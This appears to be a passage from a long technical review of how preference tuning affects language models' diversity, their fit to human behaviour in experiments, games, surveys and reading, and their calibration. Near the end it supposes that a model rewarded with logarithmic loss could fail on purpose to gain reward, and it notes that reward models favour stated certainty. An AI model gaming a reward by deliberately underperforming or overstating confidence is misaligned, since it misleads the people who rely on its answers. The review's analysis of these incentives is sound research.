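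Slocum and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a DPO-style version of the objective. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the model trained with ordinary DPO kept reusing the same doctor's name. Raising the temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced non-words. Doubling λ relative to beta added similar variety with much less loss of quality, because it rescales the probabilities of whole answers, whereas temperature rescales each token separately. Quality still fell when λ was large, and the best results lay between standard training and a proportional match to preferences. This may be partly because the preference data was noisy. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and if much of that disagreement was random error, favouring the majority helps cancel the mistakes.

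GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward and leave the penalty alone. They set a threshold for a good answer and choose an anchor z, the good answer that the starting model finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

Less likely answers got a larger bonus, which exactly offsets their lower probability, so the best model gives all good answers the same probability. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on user prompts with this change, gave 4.1 distinct kinds of answer with the reverse KL penalty and 4.6 with the forward one, up from 4.0 before training. Two standard algorithms gave 3.9 to 4.0 (each figure has a standard error of about 0.25). Scores from a second reward model, which wasn't used in training, also rose. But embedding-based diversity fell from 0.22 before training to 0.19, as it did with the standard algorithms.

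The objectives aim at quite different distributions, as the tea example makes clear. People, the starting model and the labellers all favour tea by 70 to 30, and both drinks count as good answers:

| Objective | Share of "tea" in the best model |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, beta 0.1 | 99.99% |
| Preference matching | 70% |
| Separate entropy weight, λ = 1, beta 0.1 | 72% |
| Reward rescaling | 50% |

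Preference matching agrees with people here only because the labellers' preferences happen to match what people order. If 90 percent of labellers preferred tea, the model would answer tea 90 percent of the time. Reward rescaling gives tea 50 percent of the time in both cases, which is the most varied result but not the closest to human behaviour. To preserve the human ratio, a developer could drop the bonus for unlikely answers and give every good answer the same reward.

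### Where training departs from the theory

The exact solution describes a model after training has converged. Developers often stop training earlier, which leaves the model closer to where it started. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same biased target.

Training can also change a model more than its objective calls for. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random choice between 1 and 2 and rewarded both answers equally. According to their formula, the optimal model keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet in all but one of the standard runs, across a range of betas, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The objective's solution therefore can't fully explain this collapse. With rescaled rewards, many runs kept the two numbers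 nearly even.

Chance may explain the rest. If a batch happens to contain more correct 1s than 2s, the update makes 1 more likely, so the next batch contains even more of them, and a weak penalty does little to restore the balance. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes the problem to the update rule, and proposes one that limits how much reinforcement an action can receive. The problem is worse when developers drop the KL penalty altogether, as they did for Olmo 3. If several answers then tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them satisfies the objective equally well, and the course of training alone determines which mixture the model ends up with. The remedies that change the divergence could therefore still help, because training on one objective may lose less variety than training on another, even if both have the same target.

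The theory also assumes that the reward is accurate, and a small beta magnifies errors in the reward as much as real preferences. Suppose labellers are indifferent between two answers, but 100 of them split 55 to 45, as could easily happen by chance. The fitted rewards differ by 0.2, and at a beta of 0.1 the best model gives the majority answer 88 percent of the time. Real reward models average out some of this noise by pooling evidence across many prompts, but a tuned model can still strongly favour an answer that no person strongly prefers.

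Finally, the proof that tuning moves a model away from people assumed that the model matched them to begin with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that this can fail in either direction: depending on the model and the dataset, a model's answers can be *more* varied than the target's. For any starting model, the divergence after tuning is

KL(h ‖ π*) = KL(h ‖ π_ref) + log Z − (average reward of human answers) / β

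with Z now averaged over the starting model's answers. Tuning brings the model closer to people when the last term outweighs log Z. For a large beta, that happens roughly when human answers score higher on average than the model's own. Suppose that people order tea 70 percent of the time but the starting model says "tea" only 60 percent of the time, and 60 percent of labellers prefer it. At a beta of 1, tuning raises the model to 69 percent, almost a perfect match. At a beta of 0.1 it overshoots to 99 percent. As beta approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit unless every answer that people give earns the highest reward.

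## How well tuned models predict what people do

In theory, preference tuning can make a model more or less like people. Researchers have tested this by comparing how well base models and their tuned versions predict human behavior in psychological experiments, economic games, opinion surveys and reading times. The base model usually predicts better, by a margin that ranges from slight to large, but in some settings the tuned version does better.

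### Experiments with 208,021 participants

The broadest test uses Psych-201, a dataset that Binz and colleagues assembled from contributions by many research groups. It holds 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments, on subjects including gambling, memory and moral dilemmas. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, with the instructions, everything the person saw and everything they did. In one experiment, participants press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. The participant in the sample transcript correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejects "seaplane". A model that always assigned all its probability to the correct answer would do very badly at predicting the response to "seaplane".

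The model's loss is the negative log-likelihood of each human response, given the transcript up to that point. The tuned versions did worse, by an average Cohen's d of 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images.

These effects matter little for a single choice, but they add up over many. If the losses followed a bell curve and d were 0.1, a random loss from the tuned model would be higher than a random loss from the base model about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. d is the difference in average loss divided by the spread of the losses, and that spread is wide because some responses are far harder to predict than others for any model. A slight, steady disadvantage therefore always produces a small d. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5. A d of 0.1 then means that the tuned model's average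 loss is 0.05 higher, so it gives each response about 5 percent less probability. Over a session of 100 responses, this makes the person's whole sequence of choices about 150 times less probable.

The gap between Qwen's base models and their instruction-tuned versions has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models themselves kept getting better at predicting people. This is only one model family, and its developers changed the data and the methods together, so we can't tell from the trend which change widened the gap. Still, the trend is evidence against the idea that the problem will fade as post-training matures.

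Tuned models might simply be overconfident. Suppose people choose one of two gambles 70 percent of the time. A model that gives that gamble a 95 percent probability has an average loss of 0.93, well above the minimum of 0.61, yet its top guess is right just as often as a perfect model's. So in experiments with discrete choices, Binz and colleagues also counted how often each model's top guess was right. The tuned models did worse on that count too, so tuning must sometimes change which response the model ranks as most likely. Overconfidence therefore isn't the only cause of the drop in likelihood, though it could still account for much of it.

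The prompt format doesn't explain the result either. Many tuned models are designed to be used with a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Binz and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because the tuned models did even worse with it.

The loss appears in every domain examined and is largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. People reason with rules of thumb, and training for correct answers may overwrite what the base model had learned about those rules. On the normative view, this loss is expected and desirable. That view explains the loss in psycholinguistics less well, because in many of the field's tasks people say which word comes to mind after another, or how similar two words seem, and their answers aren't mistakes that an assistant should avoid.

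Many researchers try to make a model more human-like by telling it whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores where available. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, which is practically nothing, for both base and tuned models. It was just as small in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. Perhaps the transcript already reveals a good deal about the person, so learning that they are 35 may add little after fifty of their choices. The result concerns predictions about individuals, and a persona could still shift a model's answers towards those of a group.

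### Strategic games

Shapira and colleagues found a much larger gap when they studied people responding to an opponent, rather than to a task as most Psych-201 participants do. Their main data are 10,050 decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows whether a product is good advises a buyer 20 times and profits from every sale. In the negotiation game, the players haggle over a price and either can walk away. The other two games are ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, and the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

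Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models, each pair from a single developer. They gave each model the game so far and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible moves, such as "accept" and "reject". They then correlated those probabilities with what people did. A correlation of 1 would mean the model's probability of acceptance rose and fell exactly with people's decisions. Unlike likelihood, correlation doesn't penalize a model whose probabilities are all too high or too extreme by the same proportion.

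| Decisions | Base model predicts better | Tuned version predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the multi-round games, the base model predicted people's decisions better than the tuned model in 213 of 235 comparisons. Some of the differences were large. In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, while the tuned version's had a correlation of −0.27. The tuned version therefore tended to assign a higher probability of acceptance to the offers that people turned down.

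The ratio of nearly ten to one depends partly on which comparisons count. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3, or if either put less than 80 percent of its probability on valid moves. Without this filter, the base models still have a clear lead, but it shrinks to 380 to 100, or less than four to one. The comparisons also aren't independent, since 97 of the 235 involve Qwen models, which presumably share much of their training. Nor does the base models' lead mean they predict well, since no model of either kind reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation.

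Base models received the game as plain text and tuned models received it in a chat template, the usual format for each. The base models still led by 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat template. Shapira and colleagues also varied the wording in bargaining and negotiation, for example by asking for a prediction of what a participant decided, or by describing the player as inexperienced, fair-minded or emotional. Across ten wordings, the base models were ahead in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They were also ahead by 100 to 6 when the models were instructed to maximize personal gain, so prompting an assistant to be self-interested isn't enough to make it a good model of self-interested people.

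All the human players faced language models. In the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, the opponent was given an ordinary name such as Alice, and in the other games participants knew only that they might be facing a machine. The players' decisions are therefore reactions to what a language model offered or said, and people may react differently to each other.

Both this study and Psych-201 cover only models with downloadable weights, because the developers of the leading closed models don't publish the base versions. Among the models covered, the median gap in correlation in bargaining rose from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. It is unknown whether the gap keeps growing in today's strongest assistants.

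### Where tuning improves the predictions

Tuned models predicted people's choices better in the bottom rows of the table, unlike in the rows above. The one-shot games are 2,416 two-player games that people played only once, with about 93,000 decisions in all. Tuned models were better at predicting the share of people who chose each move in 57 of 71 pairs, and they were ahead in all 12 types of game. The lotteries are 1,001 choices between two gambles, with no opponent. Tuned models led there by 62 to 28.

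The same reversal occurs within the multi-round games. In the first round of bargaining, when neither player has earlier moves to react to, the tuned version predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base models led by 82 to 4. Persuasion and negotiation shifted the same way, though the tuned versions had smaller first-round leads, of 30 to 23 in persuasion and 39 to 33 in negotiation.

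Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning gives models a normative bias toward predicting what people should do, which makes predictions more accurate when people roughly act that way and less accurate otherwise. To test for this bias, they worked out the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. In games with several rounds, people repay kindness, punish bad offers and build reputations, and a model that predicts textbook play misses this.

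Tuned models predict some human decisions better than base models do, which is good evidence that tuning doesn't cause general forgetting. If base models led elsewhere because tuning damages what a model learned in pretraining, tuned models should predict people worse everywhere. The knowledge must largely have survived, and tuning has changed which behaviour the model predicts. Tuning could still cause a narrower loss, in which models retain what they learned about simple games but make poorer use of a long record of one player's past decisions. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the base models' advantage comes from modelling the opponent, using the history or coping with unfamiliar sequences of play.

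The word "normative" also covers two different things, behaviour people approve of and equilibrium play. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to evaluators who approve of cooperative and fair answers. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which is neither cooperative nor fair. A shift towards equilibrium looks more like better calculation of payoffs than a preference for approved behaviour. Both could easily be present, and the experiments don't separate them.

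The lottery results seem to conflict with Psych-201, where tuning made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice, but the two studies test different abilities. In the lottery study, the model is given one problem at a time, and its score depends on whether its probabilities rise and fall with the share of about 30 people who chose each gamble. In Psych-201, it is given everything one person has done so far, and its score drops sharply if it is overconfident about that person's next choice. A tuned model could therefore be better at judging which gambles are popular, but worse at predicting what an individual will do next and more likely to give unpopular choices too little probability.

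### Opinion surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues turned Pew Research Center polls into a test called OpinionQA for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the first large comparison of models' opinions with the public's. They found that human feedback had narrowed models' opinions towards those of particular groups. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the test is still in use.

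*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The models had to predict how 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners or Democrats, had answered about 500 survey questions. They were scored by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn the prediction into the real distribution, so lower is better. The base model scored 0.173, barely better than the 0.178 from giving every answer the same probability. The chat version scored 0.308, far worse than that uniform guess. Two samples of real respondents differ by about 0.031.

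The chat version did so badly because it put most of its probability on one answer letter, such as A. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what it had learned about Americans. When Suh and colleagues trained both versions on the results of 3,229 other survey questions, the base model's distance fell to 0.106 and the chat version's to 0.109, nearly closing the gap. Some of the gap remained on questions from a different survey (0.121 against 0.148). These results suggest that tuning had mostly suppressed the information, although the extra training may have taught the chat version some of it again. The comparison also covers only one pair of small models from 2023.

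Before the survey training, naming a group in the prompt hardly moved the base model's answers towards that group's opinions. Afterwards, the model's answers for people with different levels of education differed in much the way real people's answers do, even for levels that were missing from its training.

### When people agree and when they don't

A much wider comparison found that tuning often helps. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, from opinion polls and personality tests to moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. They asked 45 models to predict how the answers were distributed. For a human distribution P, a prediction Q and a uniform guess U, the score is

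S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)]

where TVD is the total variation distance. (In practice the denominator is an average over the dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.) If people order tea 70 percent of the time, a prediction of 60 percent scores 50 and a prediction of 90 percent scores 0, the same as guessing. A prediction of 99 percent scores −45. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8 overall, and ten of the 45 scored below zero.

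In 13 pairs of base and tuned models, the benefit of tuning depended almost entirely on how much people disagreed. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with near-consensus. The benefit shrank steadily as answers became more evenly spread, and it turned into a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 is an even split. With two possible answers, that is a split of about 76 to 24, so a 70 to 30 split between tea and coffee would fall just on the side where tuning hurts. This is what one would expect if tuning concentrates a model's predictions, which makes them more accurate only when people agree.

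Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with a mediation analysis, a pair of regressions that estimates how much of tuning's effect passes through the lower entropy of the model's predictions. Lower entropy reduced the tuned models' performance by 1.74 points, and everything else about tuning raised it by 6.46, for a net gain of 4.72. Hu and colleagues suggest the gain comes from tuned models following instructions and taking on the described role more reliably.

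However, the two kinds of model were asked different questions. Hu and colleagues treated the base models as survey participants and took their predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, which is emulation in the terms used earlier. They asked the tuned models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from how the models were asked. When Hu and colleagues used letter probabilities to score tuned models, every tuned model they tested did much worse, and many scored far below zero. A model can evidently describe a distribution that its own answers don't follow, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states in its title.

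The SimBench and Psych-201 results are therefore compatible. A large tuned model asked for percentages should predict a town's vote better than the probabilities a base model assigns to the answer letters, at least if the town isn't closely divided, but a base model would be better for simulating an individual voter. The tuned versions' advantage on SimBench held for models above about 10 billion parameters and tended to reverse below that.

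The subjects on which even the best tuned models failed only partly fit the idea of a normative bias. The models did well on ordinary survey questions and less well on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. Their predictions were often worse than guessing that every answer was equally likely on belief in conspiracies and on a test of Machiavellianism, which asks people whether they agree with manipulating others. But they were just as poor at predicting how funny people find jokes, which doesn't involve a norm.

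Predictions were worse when the prompt described a narrower group. Five of the best models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when the prompt specified an attribute such as age or income than when they predicted the general population's answers to the same questions. The drop was 1.2 points for gender but 9.9 for how religious people are. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so these figures are probably near the worst case. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that a persona that doesn't help predict individuals will reliably help predict groups.

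### Reading times

People spend longer on a word the less they expect it, so reading times reflect their predictions. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models predict the same words as readers. They estimated reading times from word length and frequency, then added each model's surprisal, which is its loss on the word. The more surprisal improves the estimate, the more the model's predictions resemble a reader's. One set of reading times came from eye tracking and another from people who pressed a key to reveal each word.

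Tuning had no consistent effect on how well models fit reading times. It tended to worsen the fit of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 and somewhat improved that of Falcon. Among base models, those that predict text better fit reading times worse. Tuned models predict text worse than their base versions, so by that pattern they should fit reading times better. But in 32 of 34 comparisons, they fit worse than expected for a base model that predicts text equally well. Prompts that asked for simple grammar, or for the noisy predictions of a human, didn't make the tuned models fit as well as small base models.

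A low loss on human text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's predictions match what readers expect. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, found that most models predict reading times best after about two billion training tokens and less well after that. Modern base models are trained on trillions. Shlegeris and colleagues similarly found that even small models beat people at guessing the next token, because readers are surprised by names and phrases that appear thousands of times in a model's training data. Base models have still kept improving on Psych-201, so the worsening fit applies to what people expect to read, not to human behaviour in general.

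### Preference optimization on its own

Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of preference optimization. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspected that RLHF in particular worsens the fit to reading times, because Falcon, which had only supervised fine-tuning, fitted them better after tuning. But one version of GPT-3.5 in their study had also had only supervised fine-tuning, and it fitted both sets of reading times less well than GPT-3 did.

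SimBench allows a more direct look, because Hu and colleagues scored the OLMo 2 models after successive stages of training:

| Model size | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The score fell after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at every model size, but part of that drop may come from the switch from letter probabilities to stated percentages. There was no such switch between SFT and DPO, the preference optimization step, which raised the scores of the two larger models, one of them by 30 points, and lowered the score of the smallest. On this measure, preference optimization doesn't always make a model worse at predicting people, and supervised fine-tuning may do more harm.

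Results from three models in one family aren't conclusive, and they measure stated percentages, the kind of answer tuning is most likely to improve. Nobody has published the same breakdown by training stage for the likelihood of individual responses, where the evidence against tuned models is broadest. Psych-201 and Olmo 3's intermediate versions are public, so researchers could score each stage on the same people's choices.

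## Why tuned models become overconfident

Base models tend to be well calibrated (their confidence matches how often they are right), but post-training often makes them overconfident. This overconfidence partly explains why tuned models predict people badly, and it also makes it harder to decide whether to trust an assistant's answer.

### How predicting text produces calibration

Suppose a base model answers quiz questions, and the answers it gives a 70 percent probability are right only 60 percent of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that the model could then lower its loss by changing every 70 percent to 60 percent and raising the probabilities of the other answers in proportion. This would reduce the average loss on those questions by 0.02. Training should already have made such an easy improvement, so a base model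 shouldn't have this gap between confidence and accuracy.

Open-ended answers complicate the argument, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all mean the same thing. The model's probability of answering Paris is spread across all these wordings. To make that answer less likely, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first word on, which requires a good estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration only where a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

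They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of this kind, which multiplies probabilities by exponential factors as the optimum of RLHF does, would lower its loss. They also prove that a model that can track the probability of its own eventual answer needs only a little extra computation to apply such a rule. The step connecting these results, that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, is a plausible assumption.

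To measure confidence, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and used another language model to group answers to trivia questions by meaning. The tested model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, and it counted as right if that group matched the correct answer. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This included models with less than a billion parameters, so calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers are also more scattered, which lowers its confidence.

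The researchers directly tested whether calibration depends on how easily a model can predict its own answers. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five base models and trained those weights to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. The easier this was to learn, the better calibrated the original model tended to be.

Chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, breaks the condition because the model usually can't tell at the start where its reasoning will end. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident on mathematics. If 60 percent of a model's attempts reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer is almost always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60 percent. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on grade-school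 problems, but overconfident on competition problems. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that after reinforcement learning, a reasoning model's confidence is a poor guide before the reasoning begins but a good one for picking out reliable answers once it is complete.

Sampling several answers to one wording of a question measures a model's confidence only for that wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that models can give quite different answers when the same question is rephrased. Spreading the samples over several paraphrases made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

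### What rewards do to confidence

This theory gives no reason to expect a model trained to maximize a reward to avoid overconfidence. A reward for right answers "trains the answer, not the probability" (*SanSi*, 2026). Suppose one answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the only other answer has a 40 percent chance, and the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its chance earns 0.52 on average, while one that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.6. The second model is completely confident but right only 60 percent of the time.

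Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence after preference training to the preference collapse described earlier. They argue that the tendency to strongly favour one answer carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

Preference data also affects how models express confidence in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), RLHF models used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base and instruction-tuned versions did the opposite. The paper also examined human raters' choices and found that they penalized hedging but didn't favour expressions of certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently preferred the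 higher score, even on bad answers. Benchmarks also give developers who want high scores a reason to train models to guess. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes.

### Which stage does the damage

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew attention to the problem with two plots of the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Confidence closely matched accuracy before post-training but clearly didn't afterwards. The base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tested, so post-training made GPT-4's confidence less reliable without making its answers better or worse overall. The plots don't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

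A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the damage to calibration could be easy to undo. Their RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, an answer with a probability of 95 percent against a single alternative drops to 76 percent. The same temperature could work on all three tests only if RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence fairly uniformly, without scrambling which answers it was more sure of. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature can't repair.

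*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) blamed supervised fine-tuning instead. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on instructions worsened its calibration, and the damage generally grew with each pass through the data. Examples that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 seed tasks did more harm than the same number written by volunteers, perhaps because the generated examples were less varied. RLHF then caused no significant further harm. However, the model was already overconfident, and GPT-4 rather than people had ranked the answers. The RLHF run also updated only a small set of added weights, a method that had also limited the harm from supervised fine-tuning. The result therefore doesn't show that RLHF is harmless when it updates all the weights of a well-calibrated model.

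Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained with DPO was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this because supervised fine-tuning still uses the next-token loss.

The two results may be compatible. The theory applies only to a model whose loss on *new* text is hard to lower, and several passes over a small, repetitive dataset can raise that loss while the loss on the training examples keeps falling. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly argue that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers keep training them after the loss on new images has started to rise. Supervised fine-tuning would then not harm calibration when the data are varied and training stops before the loss on new text starts to rise.

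A more recent study suggests that every stage adds to the problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 factual questions to successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They counted the answers with a confidence of at least 95 percent:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
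|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The paper emphasizes that confident errors became almost 14 times as common. Much of that rise occurred because the model became confident about more answers overall, including right ones. The shares in the last column are a better guide to how far to trust a confident answer, and they roughly triple. Even those shares don't prove overconfidence on their own, because the study averages probabilities over tokens. A three-token answer at the 95 percent threshold has a probability of 86 percent as a whole. The paper's tables also disagree about whether tuning made the same models more or less accurate, so there is reason to be cautious about its exact figures.

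Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues tested tuned models on the same questions in the chat format and as plain text. For Llama 3, confident errors rose from 18 in the base model to 637 in the chat format but only 108 in plain text, so the format accounts for most of the rise. For Mistral-7B, it accounts for about half. These counts don't clearly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that tuned models are more confident about an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it, which may explain the format's effect.

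*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) isolates the effect of the training objective by training the same model on the same data each time. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been through reinforcement learning. Its calibration error was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning but 0.135 after more reinforcement learning, and similarly high after DPO. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning left models overconfident, although it improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did.

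These results are good evidence that the objective matters, but reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration noticeably worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that RLVR increased overconfidence on mathematics problems. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), Yu, Niu and colleagues trained three models with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, but the average calibration error hardly changed. It rose from 0.17 to 0.19 for Llama and stayed at about 0.26 for Qwen. The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, confident errors stayed at about 7 percent of questions after one pass of DPO but reached 11 percent after eight.

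### Repairing the confidence of a finished model

Xiao and colleagues improved the calibration of four models trained with RLHF or DPO by fine-tuning them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. The models' calibration errors fell from 14–20 percent to 2–7 percent, while accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. The models also kept most of their performance in comparisons of chat quality. Adjusting the temperature instead lowered the errors only to 6–11 percent. On questions from a different source, however, adjusting the temperature did at least as well as fine-tuning for two of the four models.

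Heavier fine-tuning, on the text of the questions as well as the answers, raised the Tülu model's accuracy from 62 to 83 percent but left a calibration error of 9 percent. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a threshold, the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. Up to that threshold, a model can be calibrated without losing accuracy, but above it some calibration error must remain. They don't know where the threshold lies for any particular model. It may also reflect the limits of training methods rather than a mathematical necessity, because a model could in principle keep all its answers and become calibrated by giving each one a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, say 83 percent.

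That model's confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check, though. Useful confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination.

Another approach is to put confidence into the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues in which the model states a confidence q with each answer and receives

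R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average reward is highest when q equals p, and that highest reward is p². The model therefore gains both from choosing the likeliest answer and from stating its chances accurately. With a 60 percent chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average by saying so and 0.2 by claiming certainty.

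If the reward used the logarithmic loss from pretraining instead of the Brier score, an answer with an accurately stated confidence of 60 percent would earn −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by failing on purpose. The Brier score prevents this because its penalty can't exceed 1. It is unclear how often models would fail on purpose to gain reward. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that could be gamed but reported no concrete evidence that their models gamed them.

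*RL-ARC* (2026) combines this reward with confidence that the model states during its reasoning. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that three methods of this kind improved calibration but worsened discrimination as training went on. The models tended to state only a few different confidence values, which left little variation for reinforcement learning to act on. When supervised fine-tuning first taught them to use a wider range, both calibration and discrimination improved.

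Yu and colleagues object that stated confidence is unstable, because a model can give different numbers for two answers that mean the same thing. They instead reward right answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong answers for disagreeing with them, so that agreement becomes a sign that an answer is right. Calibration error, averaged over four sets of questions, fell from 0.17 to 0.11 for Llama and from 0.26 to 0.11 for Qwen.

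Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model overconfident. *SanSi* trained a model to choose among listed options, using a reward whose average effect follows the Brier score. In three runs, the model's calibration error was between 0.06 and 0.09, compared with 0.08 to 0.10 for supervised training, at about the same accuracy. For confidence in facts, this favours the contingent view. The usual rewards ignore confidence, but developers can choose rewards that take it into account.

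### Being right about facts and being like people

Commenters on the forum post *are language models good at making predictions* wondered how a model trained to imitate overconfident people could be well calibrated. One pointed out that if people always rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10 percent, a model that imitated them would do the same, which would limit its calibration.

The puzzle comes from confusing the confidence a model states with the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Suppose that people who write "I'm 95 percent sure" are right 70 percent of the time. A model that imitated them perfectly would write those words as often as they do, and would also be right 70 percent of the time when it did. Its stated confidence would be 25 percentage points too high, even though its next-token probabilities would be perfectly calibrated as predictions of what people write.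 Training it to state 70 percent instead would make it more reliable but less like the people it imitates.

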